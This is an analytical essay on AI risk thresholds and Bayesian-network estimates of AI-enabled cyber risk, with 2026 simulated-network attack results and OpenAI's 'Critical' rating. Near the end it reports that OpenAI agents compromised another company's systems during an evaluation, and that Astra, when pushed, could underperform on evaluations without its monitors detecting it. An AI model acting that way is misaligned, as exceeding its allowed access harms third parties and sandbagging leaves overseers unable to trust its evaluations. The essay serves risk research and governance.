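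The last step is refusing to release the model. Safeguards are often too weak to be the only protection, so a plan for a model that approaches an intolerable threshold has to include this step. The article doesn't say who would make the final decision. The threshold paper is clearer about who does what. Regulators would set the acceptable levels of risk, and developers would have to use a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that their models stay within them. A regulator would no longer have to prove that a model is dangerous in order to object to it.

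### Objections

Outsiders may not know enough to set good thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The Berkeley group responds that governments should build up their own expertise, partly through AI safety institutes, and that developers should supply the evidence. This is reasonable, since finding a flaw in a safety case takes less knowledge than writing one. But regulators would need enough access to a model to check its developer's claims.

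It is harder to settle who can legitimately set a threshold. Raman and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't decide alone because tolerance for risk varies between institutions and countries, and damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poor one. But this variation is also a problem for any public body that sets a threshold for a model used worldwide. They recommend consulting many groups, including those most exposed to harm, but don't say whose view should prevail when these groups disagree.

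Delaying or refusing a release also denies the model to doctors, scientists and people who defend networks, not just to criminals. The article doesn't address this. The threshold paper says that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, although regulators should weigh benefits against risks at lower levels. That is persuasive about the catastrophe itself, but much less so about a threshold that deliberately leaves a margin of safety, because a model that crosses it might never have caused the catastrophe, and the benefits lost by refusing it would be real. Restricted access, which the risk management profile already recommends as a first stage before open release, would often be better than a complete refusal.

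According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a fixed baseline could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, while a baseline that moves with the market could let risk rise gradually. The Berkeley group's warning about the slippery slope answers the second problem well. On the first, Newman and colleagues say only that the whole industry could share independently set thresholds. This would help among companies that accept the thresholds or have to obey them, but it would do little about a developer elsewhere that publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model, which no regulator could then recall.

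## Measuring cyber risk with Bayesian networks, 2026

The Berkeley group's 2025 cyber thresholds described intolerable outcomes but gave no way to tell how close a model was to causing them. In January 2026, Jackson and five co-authors proposed a way to do so. Their paper, on which Jackson is first author, criticises the cyber thresholds in companies' frontier safety frameworks and suggests using Bayesian networks to turn such thresholds into probabilities.

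### Faults in the companies' thresholds

They find five common faults. The examples here come from the frameworks they compare, as worded at the time.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Too much focus on novel attacks | Meta: automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network that follows the best security practices |
| Yes-or-no cut-offs | Anthropic: the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, with no probability attached |
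| Vague words | Microsoft: "meaningful uplift" for an attacker with low to medium skill |
| Unclear baseline | Google: "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks, without saying compared with what |
| Unclear scope | G42, an Emirati company: automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", without saying who is using the model or with what tools |

Companies revise these documents, so some of the wording may have changed since. OpenAI's definition of its highest rating, "Critical", was still the same in substance in its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

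The vague wording is probably the most serious problem, because a company can decide what "meaningful" means after it has seen the test results. The criticism of baselines doesn't fit every definition. Jackson and her co-authors object that companies compare a new model with earlier models instead of with people working without AI. But Amazon's threshold counts uplift beyond publicly available "research or tools", and several of the other definitions have a different fault, which is that they name no baseline.

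A few companies had used numbers. Magic, a start-up, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs for certain attacks. Meta referred to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped this measure, and Jackson and her co-authors could not establish why.

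### How a Bayesian network works

Each node in a Bayesian network is a variable with a set of possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1. Each edge is an arrow from a "parent" node to a "child" node whose probabilities depend on the parent's state. When new evidence changes what is known about one node, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities for the others.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A phishing message is either expert or ordinary in quality, and the company's email filter is either strong or weak. Suppose that 60% of messages are expert and 70% of filters are strong. Both nodes have an arrow to a third, whether the employee opens the message:

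| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert message | 50% opened | 5% opened |
| Ordinary message | 12% opened | 1% opened |

To find the overall chance that an employee opens a message, multiply the probabilities along each of the four routes and add the results:

(0.6 × 0.3 × 0.50) + (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.12) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.128, or 12.8%.

The network also works backwards. If an employee did open a message, the chance that the filter was weak is the share of the total that came through weak filters:

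(0.0900 + 0.0144) / 0.1282 = 81%.

That chance was 30% before anyone knew the employee had opened it. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning and think it could show which combinations of events are most likely to take a model over a threshold.

A user can also change an input to see how much it matters. If AI raises the share of expert messages to 90%, the chance of an opened message rises to 17.1%. If strong filters rise to 90% instead, the chance falls to 6.5%. If both happen, the chance is 8.8%, so in this example better filters more than offset the attackers' gain.

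The choice of arrows can matter as much as the numbers. The example has no arrow between message quality and the filter, so it assumes that attackers are as likely to send expert messages to well-protected companies as to badly protected ones. If they instead favour easy targets, 90% of the messages that meet weak filters might be expert, against about 47% of those that meet strong ones. Overall, 60% of messages would still be expert and 70% of filters would still be strong, but the chance of an opened message would become 15.9%.

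The inputs have to come from somewhere, and data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse. Jackson and her co-authors suggest starting with experts' estimates and giving each a weight, as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose that experts put the share of expert messages at 60%, with a weight of 10 observations, and a test then finds that 45 of 50 AI-written messages are expert. The new estimate is

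(6 + 45) / (10 + 50) = 85%.

If the experts had been confident enough to warrant a weight of 100, the same test would have moved the estimate only to 70%. Overconfident experts can therefore make a network's estimates respond slowly to new evidence.

### The phishing case

Jackson and colleagues try the method on a revised version of their 2025 threshold for AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defences can develop. They admit that the revised wording has some of the faults they found in the companies' thresholds. They hope that breaking the threshold into measurable parts will make it precise.

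They start with social engineering, meaning attacks that manipulate people, and narrow this to phishing. They then ask how AI might affect how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose and study their targets, how much of the campaign runs automatically, and how many attacks there are. They pair each question with one about defence. Benchmarks and red teaming can supply evidence on the realism of messages. For automation, they suggest tests of planning and tool use, as well as black-market prices for malicious AI services. For defence, they would look at how quickly organisations contain an attack, how often they update their detectors, and whether they can afford the available protection.

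Some of the evidence is difficult to turn into probabilities. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, about four times as many. ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, so AI chatbots can't explain the whole increase, and the totals don't show how much of it they explain. Jackson and her co-authors therefore want separate baselines for the periods before and after generative AI became popular.

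Other evidence goes out of date quickly. In a 2023 experiment that they cite, a language model took an average of 29 seconds to make a basic phishing page but succeeded in only 31.25% of cases, partly because it could handle only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-5 could handle more than 24 times as much. A network that used the 31.25% figure in 2026 would be based on a model that few attackers would still choose.

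The case study ends with a diagram in which variables such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering" affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. The networks are illustrative, and the paper includes no validated estimates of phishing or other cyber risks. Jackson and her co-authors say that no standard method yet exists for translating AI evaluation results into probabilities, a step the whole proposal depends on.

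The diagram also stops well short of the threshold. An opened email may lead to nothing, or to the loss of a company's data. To show whether attackers were outpacing defences, the network would also have to include the number of attacks, the chance that each opened email leads to a break-in, and the cost of recovery.

### Alternatives and limits

The authors considered three other methods. Colour-coded ratings, in which assessors mark a risk as low, medium or high, depend heavily on judgement and don't show small changes. Fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, usually have a fixed structure that is hard to update. In their view, Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and records the range of results, typically needs historical data that don't exist for frontier AI.

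They are right about the coloured ratings, although they suggest that a network's last node could have the states "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". The network would at least attach a probability to each label and show where that probability came from. Their case against Monte Carlo simulation is weaker, because simulation is a way of calculating and can use experts' guesses as easily as historical records. Simulation also combines well with Bayesian networks.

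They acknowledge several limits of their method. Experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to sell products. Many networks give each node only two states, success and failure, and so leave out partial successes. Somebody also has to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. Researchers have used Bayesian networks for ship collisions and chains of industrial accidents, where data are also scarce. That is somewhat encouraging, although AI models change faster than ships do.

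Validating a network is even harder, because there is no record of intolerable AI events to check it against. Jackson and colleagues suggest a range of tests, including whether a network would have predicted known incidents, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, from earlier data. This test would be fairly weak if the network's builders already knew what had happened, and predictions made before an event would be much better evidence.

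Even a perfect Bayesian network wouldn't determine what level of risk is intolerable. It might estimate a 17.1% chance that a message is opened, but somebody would still have to decide whether that was too high. The paper calls this a societal question rather than a statistical one. It notes that most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks never chose the risk, and that public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards.

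### SaferAI's estimates

A more developed attempt had appeared only a month earlier. Jackson and colleagues cite it as the work of Barrett and others, but this is S. Barrett, who led a team for the non-profit SaferAI, and not Anthony Barrett of the Berkeley group. The team built nine models of cyber attacks, from simple phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the yearly loss without AI and then with it, using four factors:

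expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

The team divided each attack into steps, all of which must succeed, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step n given step n − 1).

Small improvements at each step therefore compound. In a hypothetical five-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 33% to 59%.

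To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked what would change if a model could solve specific tasks from two cyber benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts. It then ran the networks with Monte Carlo simulation, the method that Jackson and her co-authors had treated as an alternative.

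The results pointed to higher risk across the scenarios, but the team called its figures illustrative and said they were not forecasts. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only about 6% on average. They disagreed far more about quantities that no test of a model can measure, such as the number of attackers and the damage.

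SaferAI's models come closer to a usable risk threshold because their final output is in dollars and they give numbers that people can dispute. In their phishing sketch, Jackson and her co-authors pay more attention to what defenders might do. Both approaches depend on benchmarks, a serious weakness when AI models improve quickly. SaferAI's highest setting represents an AI model that can solve the hardest tasks the team chose from each benchmark. Once AI models pass that point, the networks can't distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one.

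### A well-protected network falls

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the complete compromise of a well-protected network, the event in Meta's threshold, as "currently" low in probability and high in impact. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulated attack run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

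By December, two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had stronger security controls than the April one and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

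The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the chance of success in each were below about 78%, so there is little doubt that the model usually succeeds under those conditions. Its chance could be much lower against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

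The test gives a good estimate for one case, in which safeguards are off, no defenders are active, and the attacker starts with extra access. A Bayesian network would be useful here because separate nodes could represent the chances that an attacker gets past the safeguards and that defenders react in time. The test result would then be one input to the overall estimate.

The January judgement was reasonable when Jackson and her co-authors made it, but their warning against paying too much attention to such attacks now looks weaker, because the rare event became a repeatable laboratory result within 11 months. In their defence, they wanted evaluators to track the abilities that make up such an attack, such as exploring a computer network and planning in several stages. This could have given early warning if somebody had kept the Bayesian network up to date.

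That would have been demanding. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over 11 months, the first rate implies growth of about 2.6 times and the second about 5.1 times, so a network that still relied on the November estimate would have underestimated the task length by a factor of about two.

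### What the "Critical" rating changed

OpenAI had given both models its "Critical" cyber rating before AISI published, and AISI said its results supported the rating. A model qualifies if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

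The rating had consequences before OpenAI was sure that it applied. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating, its first at this level, and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. (A two-week pause in some training had a different cause, an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber evaluation.)

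Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly. It planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people working on defence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists stricter isolation during development, training to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and monitoring that covers the model's tool use. The rating changed the timing and terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI chose the threshold, applied it, and judged its own safeguards sufficient, the arrangement the Berkeley group had objected to in 2025.

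These events partly vindicate the yes-or-no cut-offs that Jackson and colleagues had criticised. A simple threshold, with a rule for when a company can't rule out having crossed it, led to action within weeks. But the "Critical" rating leaves out a lot about the model's abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and the model solved none at the "elite" level. A successor could do far better at every level and still have the same rating, because "Critical" is the top of OpenAI's scale.

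Test results may also become less reliable inputs. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A network that used such scores would understate the risk.

The safeguards are just as hard to quantify. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and can stop suspicious activity, so the true figure could be much lower. OpenAI's announcements don't include estimates of how likely a determined attacker is to get past all these safeguards, or how much harm would follow.
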